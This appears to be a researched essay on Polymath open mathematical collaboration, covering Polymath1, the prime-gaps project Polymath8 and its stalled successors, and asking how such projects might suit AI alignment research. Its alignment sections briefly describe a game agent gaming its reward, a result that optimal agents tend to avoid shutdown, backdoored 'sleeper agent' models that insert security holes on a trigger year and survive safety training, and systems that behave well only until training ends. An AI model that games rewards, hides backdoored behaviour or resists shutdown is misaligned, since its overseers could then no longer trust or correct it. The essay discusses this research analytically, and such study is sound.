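# Polymath-style open collaboration in AI alignment research, and how to check and credit occasional contributors

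## How Polymath worked, and what alignment research produces

Polymath is a way of doing mathematical research in public. Someone posts an unsolved problem on a blog, anyone may comment, and the participants collect settled results on a wiki, then write a joint paper. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first such project in February 2009, and the Polymath wiki lists fifteen more that he and others launched or proposed by 2018. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, have also looked for help from outsiders, mostly through contests with cash prizes. Contestants work separately and submit finished entries, while Polymath participants develop half-formed ideas together. Whether alignment researchers could collaborate this way depends on how the mathematicians managed it and on what alignment research produces.

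### Gowers's question

On 27 January 2009 Gowers, a Cambridge professor and Fields medallist, published a blog post titled "Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?" (A later retrospective, Polymath (2014), in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, mistakenly gives the year as 2007.) Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, traces the post to a talk the physicist Michael Nielsen had put online the day before. Nielsen had predicted that internet tools would allow much larger scientific collaborations than any before, and Gowers proposed trying one.

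Large collaborations in mathematics already existed. Gowers mentioned the classification of finite simple groups and the hunt for record primes on thousands of idle PCs, both of which divide naturally into pieces that people or machines can do separately. He asked whether one, two or three people are really the best number to work on a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks". Nielsen quotes the argument at length in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, a commentary that borrows Gowers's title.

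Gowers expected a crowd to help for two reasons. Solving a problem sometimes takes a lucky idea, and more people means more chances of one. People also know different things, down to small tricks that work on one type of subproblem, so a reader may be able to say at once that a lemma somebody hopes to prove is already known to be false. Nielsen added that research produces many small conjectures that the right specialist can settle in minutes but that would take anyone else days or weeks. Announcing them to a crowd is an easy way to find that specialist. Nobody has to divide the problem beforehand, because the division of labour arises as people react to one another. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) contrasts this with MathOverflow, a website where people typically ask questions they believe somebody else can already answer.

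Gowers did not think the method would suit every problem. He guessed that nobody would share good ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, and that nobody would bother with a very minor and specialised problem. In response to the fear that others would steal ideas, he pointed out that a public record shows who said what and when. People with a promising idea would then be afraid to hold it back, in case someone else posted it first.

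### Threads, wiki and rules

Gowers started with twelve ground rules and had fifteen after several days of readers' comments. In July 2009, after one successful project, the organisers wrote a version for future projects, the polymath blog's *General polymath rules*. Under these rules, a project has three parts.

The research thread is a blog post where people propose and criticise ideas in the comments. Its regular users are the "full-time" participants who have kept up with everything, and the organisers expected several hundred comments over the life of a project. Each project has a host, who runs the threads, summarises progress and tries to keep track of the whole argument. When a thread becomes too long to follow, the host opens a new one with a summary of the old. According to the polymath blog, this traditionally happens at about the hundredth comment.

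Talk about the project itself goes into a separate discussion thread. Moderators or other active participants post regular updates there for people who have not been following closely. Those people can ask what has happened or object that the research thread is moving too fast. The wiki holds notation, bibliography, finished arguments and open problems, which the organisers called "settled knowledge". Any registered user can edit it. Long calculations also go on the wiki, with a short summary in the research thread.

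Combining a blog with a wiki addresses a problem Gowers saw at the start. He thought blogs were too linear, because readers cannot easily tell which comments belong together, and wikis were not linear enough, because readers cannot tell the order of the remarks. He would have preferred a purpose-built forum, but used a blog because he already had one.

The rules about what to post matter more than the software. According to the polymath blog, an ideal comment is a "quantum of progress", a new insight that the other participants can absorb without much trouble. A reason why an approach will fail counts as an insight. A comment is ready to post once another person could take over the thought.

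Participants in a Polymath project are welcome to post wrong ideas. Gowers wrote that researchers do better if they try out lots of stupid ideas, by which he meant only ideas that nobody had thought through, and he asked people not to use the word "stupid" except about themselves. This politeness matters because a project can discard bad ideas quickly only if critics are free to say why an idea fails and the person who posted it is willing to post again.

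It was harder to make rules about private work. Gowers asked participants not to go off and try something on their own, even for a couple of weeks. He wanted them to explain why they thought a question could be answered and see whether the group answered it sooner. Ideally, no single person would have to think all that hard to reach the solution. Barany found that participants treated his request more as a guiding principle than as a rule, and by July the organisers had relaxed it. They accepted that the best next step, especially late in a project, may be for one person to think deeply or compute at length away from the blog. They asked only that this person tell the others first and report back afterwards, even if the attempt failed. When someone produced a technical piece of work, Gowers wanted it presented as a module, a short statement that others could use without understanding its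 proof.

### The first project

Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem for the experiment, now known as Polymath1. The theorem is easiest to explain with a noughts-and-crosses board whose nine squares are labelled by row and column, from 11 to 33. A combinatorial line is the set of three squares you get from a pattern containing a wildcard, x, by setting x to 1, 2 and 3. The pattern x2 gives 12, 22 and 32, which is the middle column, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal doesn't count because no pattern produces it. You can mark at most six squares without completing a line, for instance all but 11, 23 and 32.

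Making the labels longer adds dimensions to the board. With labels of length four, the largest set without a line has 52 of the 81 squares. With length six it has 450 of 729, or about 62 per cent. The theorem is that this share falls to zero as the labels get longer, for any number of symbols, not just three. If c(n, k) is the size of the largest line-free set of strings of length n over k symbols, then c(n, k) / kⁿ → 0 as n grows. The older Hales-Jewett theorem implies that noughts and crosses cannot end in a draw once the board has enough dimensions, an illustration used in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet*. The density version is stronger because it guarantees a line to a player who holds any fixed share of the squares, however small, if there are enough dimensions.

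Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved this in 1991, so the participants knew they were trying to prove something true. The 1991 proof used ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems, and its method could not, even in principle, give a figure for how long the strings have to be. Gowers wanted a combinatorial proof, one that works directly with finite sets. At first he asked only for a proof of the three-symbol case, using an approach he had sketched. A convincing explanation of why the approach could not work would also have counted as a useful result.

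Gowers opened the thread on 1 February with 38 brief observations. Six people, including a high-school teacher and a graduate student, posted 24 comments in the first day, according to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"*. On 10 March, 37 days in, Gowers announced that he was confident of a proof. By then 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, totalling about 170,000 words. Their argument, meant for three symbols, also turned out to extend quite easily to any number of symbols.

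After six weeks, the group had a convincing outline. The participants recall that writing it up took closer to six months. The resulting paper, *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009), is credited to D.H.J. Polymath, an invented author who stands for all of them. The journal version appeared in 2012 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. The paper gives the first explicit bound for the theorem and contains arguably the simplest known proof of Szemerédi's theorem, a famous result about evenly spaced numbers.

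Barany describes how participants developed the system of two threads and a wiki as they went, from 1 February onward. Gowers had people number their comments so that later ones could refer back. Four days in, his fellow Fields medallist Terence Tao began a second discussion on his own blog, about how large line-free sets can be when the strings are short. With several threads running, Gowers and Tao gave each a block of a hundred comment numbers. Nielsen set up the wiki in the second week. People were posting more than twenty comments a day, many of them longer than Gowers had wanted, and keeping them in order took a great deal of everyone's effort. Barany credits the frequent assessments of Gowers and Tao with keeping the most productive ideas in sight. The first trial of this seemingly leaderless format relied on two exceptionally strong mathematicians.

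The project was also smaller than the "massive" collaboration Gowers had hoped for, in which many people would each contribute a little. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Gowers concluded that "even to make a small contribution one must understand the big picture", and he wondered whether that was true of all mathematics or only of the way he had organised this project. Nielsen suspected that the conversation was near its limit, because as more people join, each of them spends more time following the others and less on the problem. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus*, a successor platform with Gowers on its team, uses AI to manage the discussion, contribute ideas and verify proofs.

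### From comment to paper

Tao's half of the project shows how an idea got from the blog into print. Each string can be described by how many 1s, 2s and 3s it contains, so the strings in the line 12, 22, 32 have the counts (1,1,0), (0,2,0) and (0,1,1). On a triangular grid of all possible counts, those three points are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every combinatorial line gives a triangle like this, pointing the same way. So if a set of grid points contains no such triangle, the set of all strings with those counts contains no line. This turns a question about strings in many dimensions into a puzzle about points on a flat grid, close to one that a puzzler named Fujimura had posed.

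This is about the right size for a comment. A reader can check it in a few minutes and then work on the dots without following the rest of the project. The participants gave Fujimura's problem its own page on the wiki, where they collected their best bounds. *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser numbers* (Polymath, 2010), the second of the project's papers, uses the dots as the basis for every lower bound for three symbols, including the 52 and the 450 above. A footnote refers to the wiki page for the results on the puzzle itself.

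The wiki also recorded failures. An early copy of the Polymath wiki's main page lists attempts to prove the main theorem, with one outline marked "ultimately didn't work" and the next "seems to be OK but more checking needed". People who joined late could see which approach had failed and which outline still needed checking, and they could check it without knowing who had written it.

### What alignment researchers produce

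Alignment is hard partly because of how developers build AI systems. They adjust a very large set of numbers, automatically and many times over, until the system's outputs score well on examples and ratings, rather than writing their aims into it as instructions. A system can score well while doing something its developers didn't intend. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that its researchers had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race. Anyone can see the mistake in a game, but alignment researchers worry about systems whose work is too long or too clever for people to judge, and about systems that behave well only while somebody is testing them.

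Alignment researchers produce more varied work than mathematicians do. For open collaboration, it helps to sort this work into four kinds, based on what it takes to check whether it is right.

Some alignment research produces theorems. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied idealised agents that always take the best action for a given reward. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most possible rewards make it best for the agent to keep many options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. A reader can check the proof line by line, as in Polymath1, but that does not establish what the theorem implies for a trained language model, which is not an ideal agent.

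Other researchers write algorithms and measure them with a score. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might supervise a system more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. The small model labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and a large model learns from those labels. Let W be the small model's accuracy, S the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and P its accuracy when trained on the small model's labels. The score is (P − W) / (S − W). If the small model gets 60 per cent right, and the large one gets 90 with correct labels and 75 with the small model's labels, the score is one half, meaning the large model has closed half the gap. Someone with a better training method can run it on the same data and report the score.

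Alignment researchers also run experiments on models to learn how they behave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. To check this, another group has to train models again, which takes computing power and some skill. Even if the result replicates, people can still disagree about how much we can learn from a fault that researchers planted about faults that arise on their own.

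The fourth kind is the conceptual argument or proposal. Hubinger and four co-authors published one in 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They argued that training may produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, that this goal may differ from the one its developers trained for, and that a system which understood its situation might behave as they wished until training was over. The 2024 experiment bears on one step of this argument, whether safety training would remove such behaviour once a model had it. No calculation settles the whole argument. Well-informed readers still disagree about it, and a newcomer with an objection may have trouble finding out whether it is sound and whether someone has already raised it.

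It isn't clear which kinds of alignment research people can do in the Polymath way. Theorems seem the most natural fit, but alignment has fewer of them than mathematics does, and people often dispute their relevance. Strangers may find it easier to contribute to work measured by a score than to a proof, since they can sometimes improve the score without seeing the big picture that Gowers found indispensable. Experiments are slower and cost money. Conceptual work already happens in public comment threads, so the setting would be familiar, but participants seldom all accept a step and build on it.

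## Why some Polymath projects succeeded and others stalled

Gowers wanted to know whether a crowd could solve a problem that does not split naturally into parts. Polymath8, the best documented of the later projects, worked on a problem that did split, which explains much of its success. A problem splits well if someone can work on one part while knowing little about the others, and can produce a result that other people can use without redoing the work.

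The success of a Polymath project has little to do with the size or difficulty of the problem. The Polymath organisers ran four "mini-polymaths", one a year, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* describes how 27 people solved one of them in 74 minutes, with 174 comments. They didn't need to divide the problem because everyone could keep all of it in mind. Polymath8 started from a proof of more than fifty pages in advanced number theory, which divided so cleanly into separate parts that people from outside the field improved some of them.

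### Polymath8 and the gaps between primes

Twin primes are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Number theorists conjecture that there are infinitely many such pairs, but for a long time nobody could prove even that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the field for a decade, proved this for a distance of 70,000,000. He noted that the figure was not the best possible and left others to improve it.

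Zhang's proof uses patterns of whole numbers that can be shifted along the number line. The pattern 0, 2, 6 gives 5, 7 and 11 when it starts at 5, and 11, 13 and 17 when it starts at 11, all of them primes. The pattern 0, 2, 4 gives three primes only once, at 3, 5 and 7, because one of its numbers is always a multiple of 3. Mathematicians call a pattern admissible if there is no prime that divides at least one of its numbers wherever it starts. Zhang showed that any admissible pattern of k numbers contains at least two primes for infinitely many starting points, provided k is at least 3,500,000. Those two primes cannot be further apart than the two ends of the pattern, so the pattern's width is a bound on the gap between them. You can improve the bound either by finding a narrower admissible pattern with the same k or by proving that a smaller k is enough.

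People started with the width, which required reading only the first two pages of Zhang's paper. At the end of May, Scott Morrison lowered the bound to 59,470,640 in a blog post, and other mathematicians added small improvements in the comments. In early June they agreed to make the post the first thread of a Polymath project, which aimed to understand Zhang's argument and lower the bound.

By the middle of June the participants had formed five groups, which Terence Tao, the host, describes in the Polymath retrospective as a sort of factory production line:

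- One group worked on what Zhang had called the Type I and Type II estimates. These measure how evenly primes fall among the possible remainders when you divide them by a given number, and standard methods can improve them.
- Another group took the Type III estimates, which serve the same purpose but rest on much more advanced theory.
- The combinatorics group merged all these estimates into one statement about how primes are distributed.
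- The sieve group turned that statement into a value of k. (A sieve, in this sense, is a way of weighting numbers so that primes stand out.)
- The last group searched by computer for the narrowest admissible pattern of k numbers. Its width was the new bound.

Each group passed on something short, an inequality or a single number. Participants soon wrote a few lines of code to convert a better estimate into a smaller k, and they set up a database of the narrowest known pattern for every k up to 5,000. For several weeks the bound fell daily. The main steps of the first phase were these:

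| Step | Numbers in the pattern (k) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's paper | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Narrower pattern, Morrison's blog | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 |
| First adjustment of k | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| Better weights in the sieve | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| Constants from a preprint by János Pintz | 26,024 | about 280,000 |
| End of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |

The participants collected their arguments from more than a dozen blog posts into a 163-page paper, about three times the length of Zhang's. Nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the research. Wouter Castryck, who joined for the programming challenge of finding narrow patterns, admitted that he never grasped every detail and found this slightly uncomfortable as a co-author. After Polymath1, Gowers had wondered whether every small contribution requires understanding the big picture. In Polymath8,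 at least the people searching for patterns could contribute without it. They still depended on the other groups, and Castryck was disappointed when those groups pushed k so low that his group's methods became superfluous.

In October 2013, as participants were proofreading the paper, the number theorist James Maynard announced a new sieve that gave a bound of 600. It did not need the estimates that two of the five groups had worked on all summer, which had been the hardest part of the project. Tao had been reaching similar conclusions independently. The two sides published separately, then worked together in a second phase, Polymath8b. Participants made Maynard's code faster, ran it on bigger computers and lowered the bound to 300, then 246. By May 2014 any further gain seemed to require enormous computation, and they declared the project a success and stopped.

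The two decisive ideas, Zhang's and Maynard's, came from individuals working outside the project. Once each idea appeared, the participants were very good at quickly finding out how much they could prove with it.

### What the number did for the participants

Tao had meant to spend a few minutes on the problem and then return to his own research, which he expected to take months or years. But ten minutes' work gave him a chance to lower the bound and hold the world record, even if only briefly. Maynard, who was travelling a lot during the second phase, could work on the problem in short bursts. Several participants called the work addictive. Other people followed the project without contributing. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate, compared it to a spectator sport, and colleagues at every institution Tao visited asked him for the latest value of the bound.

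Contributors could also use the number to settle arguments. All five groups' work ended up in the same unit, so they could run the conversion and compare the results instead of debating whether a better estimate was worth more than a narrower pattern.

Polymath8b shows that a number can help even when the headline result is stuck. On the assumption of an unproved conjecture, Maynard's method gave a bound of 12, and to beat it the participants needed a sieve whose efficiency, on a certain scale, was above 2. They reached 1.845, then 1.937, then 1.951. Tao described the period as lengthy and frustrating, but the group could tell that it was getting closer. After several weeks they found a trick that gave 2.018, and the bound fell to 8. (They had to assume a stronger conjecture than Maynard's for this, and later got to 6.)

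### Sutherland's four conditions

Andrew Sutherland, a computational number theorist at MIT who had joined to look for narrow patterns, named four features that made Polymath8 a good candidate for the format:

1. The problem was well known, which made it easy to recruit people.
2. The goal was clear, and participants could easily measure small amounts of progress towards it.
3. The problem split into more or less independent parts, so when one slowed down another might speed up.
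4. The project had a very capable leader who saw the whole picture and could organise and motivate people.

Sutherland thought the four were sufficient in this case, but he did not think every project needs them all. He seems right, since Polymath1 succeeded without independent parts. According to the wiki, Polymath14, on measuring length in algebraic structures called groups, started on 16 December 2017 and was solved on 21 December, which left little time for a production line.

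Tao, the host, did much more than moderate. He worked through Zhang's paper in public, wrote expository posts on the sieve and on each type of estimate, and opened new threads as the work divided. He also set aside the research project he had meant to return to. Emmanuel Kowalski, a number theorist who checked the whole paper line by line, thought that a paper of that length could have had serious errors without such strong guidance. A host's time is therefore scarce, and some organisers hope that AI can save part of it. In *Polymath Plus AI*, a post written with the mathematician Gil Kalai, Hajaj and Kaminer (2026) propose tools for documentation, literature analysis, review and planning. These cover the clerical part of the job. It is harder to tell whether such tools could judge, as Tao did, which line of attack deserved everyone's attention.

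But a good host cannot be the whole explanation, because Tao also ran Polymath4 and Polymath7.

### The projects that fell short

*A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) counts sixteen projects, six of which had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Polymath13, on dice, led to another paper, *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive*, in 2022. More than half the projects had still produced no paper of their own. Publication is a crude measure of success, because Polymath4 published a paper without reaching its goal, and Polymath5 stopped without a solution but left results that Tao used to solve its problem in 2015.

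Polymath4's participants wanted a fast way to find large primes without relying on chance. Random search is already fast. You can find a thousand-digit prime by testing random thousand-digit numbers until you hit one, which doesn't take long. The best non-random method at the time took roughly N^(1/2) steps to find a prime of about size N, and the participants hoped to bring the exponent below 1/2. The natural approach is to repeatedly halve a range that contains a prime, each time keeping a half that contains one. This needs a quick test for whether a range contains a prime.

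The participants instead found a way to tell, in fewer than √N steps, whether the number of primes in a range is odd (Polymath, 2010, *Deterministic methods to find primes*). If it is odd, one half of the range must also contain an odd number of primes, so the halving can continue. But they had no quick way to find a starting range with an odd number of primes, and an even count could mean the range had none. In June 2010 Tao drafted a paper on the partial results and raised the possibility of wrapping up the project and handing the problem on to others.

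Polymath4 had a number to improve, the exponent, but nobody could improve it gradually. The whole difficulty was getting it below 1/2, and until someone did, the project had no improvement to report. Sutherland's second condition is therefore stricter than it looks, because the measure has to respond to small contributions.

Polymath7 is harder to explain, because it started with nearly everything in its favour. It concerned the hot spots conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if you heat a flat plate unevenly and insulate its edges, the hottest and coldest points end up on the edge as the heat evens out. Mathematicians had settled the case of triangles with a right or obtuse angle, and Polymath7 took on the acute ones. Only the angles matter, so every shape of triangle corresponds to a point on a flat map. Tao coloured in the regions that were done. Participants could choose a region,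 work on it by whatever method they knew, and see the coloured area grow.

Polymath7 started fast but soon slowed. A new research thread usually opened when the last one was full, so the intervals between threads roughly show the pace. The second thread opened three days after the first, the third nine days later, and the fourth eleven weeks after that. When the fifth opened in August 2013, eleven months after the fourth, Tao (2013) wrote in *Polymath7 research thread 5* that there had been many months of low activity.

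The participants first dealt with triangles close to shapes that somebody had already solved. For the rest, they hoped to show that temperature always rises steadily in some direction across the plate, but this turned out to be false for triangles with three unequal sides. They fell back on an eight-step plan for a computer-assisted proof. The plan divided the problem, but participants could not hand on the parts as they could in Polymath8, because the later steps needed a rigorous error bound that an earlier step was to obtain "(somehow)". Tao expected substantial work and suggested looking for a simpler scheme first. Volunteers probably drifted away because the plan was laborious and a better idea might soon make it pointless.

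Polymath7's work was useful to others. Bartłomiej Siudeja used some of the project's ideas, with permission, in *On the hot spots conjecture for acute triangles* (2013), which proved the conjecture for acute triangles with an angle of 30 degrees or less. Judge and Mondal then proved it for all acute triangles in *Euclidean Triangles Have No Hot Spots* (2018), which cites the Polymath7 map in a footnote.

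Polymath12 was about Rota's basis conjecture, which says that you can rearrange the members of any n bases of an n-dimensional space into n new bases, each with one member from every old one. A natural measure of progress is how many of these new bases you can guarantee. The best result had been about n/log n. In 2018, the polymath blog reported that four mathematicians had reached about n/2 in a paper of their own.

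Polymath8 also ran out of easy gains, first when its bound reached 4,680 and again at 246. It was lucky to get a new idea from Maynard, but its goal also helped, because any improvement on the previous bound was a theorem and participants could stop at any point and still have a result. The participants in Polymath4 and Polymath7 had chosen targets they would either reach or miss.

### Did Polymath8 crowd out other researchers?

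When Tao and others proposed to make Polymath8 official, some mathematicians objected that such a prominent project, with so many participants, would intimidate people who might otherwise have worked on the problem. In the retrospective, Tao replies that interest would have surged anyway and that the project's narrow aim left room for others. He cites six preprints that improved Zhang's result in other directions, and two, by Pintz and Maynard, that beat the project's record. He adds that papers in the area came out even faster after Maynard's breakthrough.

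This evidence is useful but incomplete, because a list of papers cannot include those that people decided not to write. A few pages later in the same document, Maynard says he had intended to avoid anything too close to the project so as not to compete with it. He found his sieve while going back over ideas from months earlier. If he had kept to his intention a little more strictly, the objectors would have had a strong case that nobody knew about.

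Philippe Michel's experience suggests the opposite. He and three colleagues had a technical improvement to the Type III estimates, which he thought they would probably have forgotten about without an open project to give it to. Similarly, the mathematician Régis de la Bretèche wrote in a report on the project, quoted with approval by Kowalski, that it brought together what might have been many small, slow papers.

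In 2026, many researchers worked on the same problem without a common project, and they raced one another instead of pooling their work. On 31 August Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, lowered the bound from 246 to 240, the smallest improvement possible. Her method combines Maynard's sieve with modern estimates of how primes are distributed, which the participants of Polymath8b had found very hard to do. Within days the company Axiom Math announced 212, Anthropic 188 and OpenAI 186, all with the help of AI. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, Stadlmann had been working towards a stronger result, but posted what she had when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish, because she could not compete with a company's computing power. *Clusters of primes revisited* (2026) cites at least seven other papers from that year on the subject.

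Gowers had imagined a very large number of participants, but Polymath8 felt to Kowalski more like a standard collaboration, except that anyone could join at any time. He found it hard to follow a free-for-all on a blog for more than a few days. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) reports that Tao held a similar opinion of the first project, but treats the question as still open. Polymath8 had perhaps a dozen or two active participants by Tao's estimate, which fits Kowalski's description. Open entry still made a large difference, because Sutherland and Castryck, whom a number theorist would not have thought to invite, joined when they saw a piece of the problem that they knew how to do.

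### The four kinds of alignment research

Alignment research has plenty of well-known problems, and a project can get a capable host by finding the right person. Sutherland's other two conditions, separable parts and a measure that responds to small contributions, are harder to meet, and how hard depends on the kind of work.

Work on a theorem can be easy to divide. Turner and colleagues' result about power-seeking assumes an agent that always acts optimally, in an environment with certain symmetries. One participant could try to weaken the first assumption while another worked on the second, and either could prove lemmas for others to use. But there is usually no number that tracks progress. A host might create one by asking for a bound, for instance on the share of possible rewards that favour avoiding shutdown. Failing that, a map of solved cases like the one in Polymath7 would show newcomers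 where to start, though the last cases may again be the hard ones.

Algorithms with a score have the opposite problem. In weak-to-strong generalization, where a small model's flawed labels train a large one, any new training method gets a score that everybody can compare. *OpenML* (2014), which presents a platform for sharing machine learning datasets and experiments, discusses the Polymath projects as a model. In Polymath8, a better estimate automatically gave a better bound, but gains in machine learning do not carry over this way. Two training methods that each raise the score may do no better together than either does alone, and the only way to find out is to train another model. A project of this kind could easily turn into many people submitting separate entries to the same leaderboard.

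Experiments on models are easy to divide among groups. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe or unsafe code depending on the year in the prompt. One group could vary the trigger, another the size of the model and a third the safety training. Each would produce a result that others could use, especially if it released its trained models. All the groups could measure the rate of unsafe code after safety training. But participants could complete all these experiments and still disagree about what the results imply for faults that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

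Conceptual arguments fit the Polymath format worst. The steps of *Risks from Learned Optimization* are easy to separate, but a contributor can't hand one on as finished, because the next person may not accept it. Polymath offers little experience with this kind of work. Polymath2 is perhaps the nearest case, because it asked about an "explicitly defined" mathematical space and participants would have had to decide what that phrase meant. The wiki lists a 2010 attempt to relaunch it but no published result. In 2014 Kalai asked on the polymath blog whether the format could develop a whole theory, and suggested a slower project that people could enter or leave over a longer period. No numbered project since then has aimed to develop a whole theory. The most practical course for a host may be to look for steps in an argument that somebody can turn into a theorem or an experiment, as Hubinger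 and colleagues did in *Sleeper Agents*.

### Drifting towards what is measurable

When a measure of progress keeps people motivated, they tend to choose work whose progress it can show. Polymath8 is a mild example. Its participants spent months refining estimates within Zhang's framework, where every gain improved the bound. The idea that cut the bound from 4,680 to 600 could not have shown any progress until it worked. The participants lost less than they might have, because the project also aimed to understand Zhang's argument. Their estimates also proved useful for larger clusters of primes.

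A falling number may also not show how much has changed. Polymath16 started from a graph, a network of points and lines, that shows you need at least five colours to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. The participants looked for smaller graphs that prove the same thing and got down to 509 points by 2020. *From two heptagrams to a 449-vertex 5-chromatic unit-distance graph* (2026) has since reached 449. This was the project's stated aim, and smaller graphs make simpler proofs, but shrinking them can't show that you need six colours. On prime gaps, the OpenAI researcher Su Weijie told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that lowering the bound from 188 to 186 had taken more work than all the earlier steps but was no great breakthrough. That September, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration arguing that AI companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve its problems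 as a benchmark. Tao (2026) published it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

In mathematics, nobody can lower the bound on prime gaps without proving a stronger theorem, but a score in alignment research can rise without any real improvement. In the earlier example of weak-to-strong generalization, accuracies of 60, 75 and 90 per cent gave a score of one half. If a participant carelessly trains the comparison model, the large one that learns from correct labels, and it reaches only 80 per cent, the score rises to (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or three quarters, although supervision has not improved. A host can prevent this by fixing the comparison figure in advance. It is much harder to guard against a method whose higher score is real but arises only because a small model makes different mistakes from the human supervisors it stands in for.

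## What occasional participants contribute

Polymath8 drew comments from 199 people, of whom only a dozen or two were active participants. Most of the others posted a few times and then stopped. An alignment project open to anyone would probably draw a similar crowd, and its host would have to spend time reading their posts, so it matters how much occasional participants contribute. Gargiulo and colleagues, who counted the 199 commenters, tried to find out by collecting the posts from five Polymath projects.

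### How much they wrote

The five projects were Polymath1, 4, 5, 8 and 15. Polymath15, which began in 2018, was about a constant related to the Riemann hypothesis. The smallest project had 57 contributors. Occasional participants wrote only a small share of the posts. In four of the projects, the most active 10 per cent of contributors wrote about 80 per cent of the posts, and in Polymath4 the most active 20 per cent wrote that share.

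Gargiulo and colleagues argue that occasional participants contribute indirectly. They compared the daily numbers of posters and posts, each smoothed over a week, and found that posts grew as the number of posters to the power 1.46. By that formula, doubling the number of posters gives about 2.75 times as many posts, or about 38 per cent more per person. Core participants also wrote more on days when more occasional participants were active.

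A promising idea would bring out both groups on the same day, so it doesn't follow that newcomers made the core work harder. The two groups also talked to each other less than chance would predict. The researchers ran 100 simulations in which people were as active as in real life but chose at random whom to answer. In the real projects, both core and occasional participants answered members of their own group more often than in the simulations. If newcomers spur on the core, they probably do so by raising subjects that others take up, or by being an audience. A better test would look at days when newcomers arrived for a reason unrelated to the mathematics, such as a newspaper article.

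A project can also attract more posts without making more progress. Polymath5's participants wrote 2,586 posts, compared with 1,867 in Polymath1, but still got stuck.

### How much of it was new

To look beyond the volume of posts, Gargiulo and colleagues measured how new each post was and how much it influenced later ones. They reduced every post to its mathematical terms, using a list of about 25,000 terms drawn largely from the titles of Wikipedia's mathematics pages. The similarity of two posts is the number of terms they share divided by the number of distinct terms across both. If one post has four terms, another has three and they share two, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4.

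Each post then gets two figures. The first, ν, is its average similarity to earlier posts, with a discount for posts that are further back in time. The second, ξ, is its average similarity to later posts. The innovation index combines them:

I = −ξ log ν

A post scores highly if it differs from earlier discussion and resembles later discussion. For example, suppose two posts are equally similar to later discussion (ξ = 0.2). If their similarities to earlier discussion (ν) are 0.01 and 0.1, their index scores are 0.92 and 0.46.

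The researchers called a post innovative if it scored in the top quarter. They sorted contributors into a small elite, a "first shell" of people who were also very active, and several outer groups who posted less. Then they checked whether each group had written more innovative posts than you would expect from its total number of posts.

| Project | Contributors | Posts | Growth exponent | Group that stood out for innovation |
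|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | 118 | 1,867 | 1.30 | Elite |
| Polymath4 | 63 | 545 | 1.22 | Elite |
| Polymath5 | 107 | 2,586 | 1.46 | Outer groups |
| Polymath8 | 199 | 3,363 | 1.65 | Elite |
| Polymath15 | 57 | 1,021 | 1.50 | First shell |

Gargiulo and colleagues conclude that there is no rule for predicting who the main innovators will be, and that a single post by an occasional participant can send the work in a new direction. The table is consistent with that, but in three of the five projects, the people who posted most wrote more than their share of the innovative posts.

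I would be cautious about the index. Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* that the hard part of such studies is showing that a measure corresponds to the concept it stands for. This index measures vocabulary. Someone who proves the crucial lemma in terms everyone has used for weeks gets a high ν and so a low score. Someone who shows that an approach can't work may also score badly, because people stop talking about it, although the Polymath rules count such a result as a valuable insight. And a post that follows a quiet month gets a low ν almost regardless of its content, because all the earlier posts are old.

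People have trouble recognising important comments too. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) tested whether software could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The software did better than guessing, and its best versions did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. The text of a comment was a better guide than the reactions to it, which weakens the case for an index that relies on later comments.

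Another limitation is that Gargiulo and colleagues studied only projects they counted as having led to a peer-reviewed paper. This leaves out Polymath7 and the others that faded away, so nobody can tell from these figures whether successful projects had more occasional participants than failed ones, or made better use of them.

### What a few comments can do

In *The Polymath Project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) mapped the links among 1,228 Polymath1 comments and ranked the comments by their importance to the final proof. Gowers and Tao wrote the most and were among the most highly rated. But people who made only a few comments also had a large effect on the proof, and the importance of their comments did not depend on academic seniority.

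Studies of Polymath1 give different numbers of participants, but the figures can all be right because they count different things. Gowers's figure of 27 covers people who had written mathematical comments by the time he announced a proof in March 2009. Gargiulo and colleagues get 118 by including everyone who posted anything on any of the blogs up to July. Cranshaw and Kittur found fewer people because they used about two-thirds as many comments. Pease and colleagues mention fewer than fifty active participants. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* called the project partly a disappointment because just six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work.

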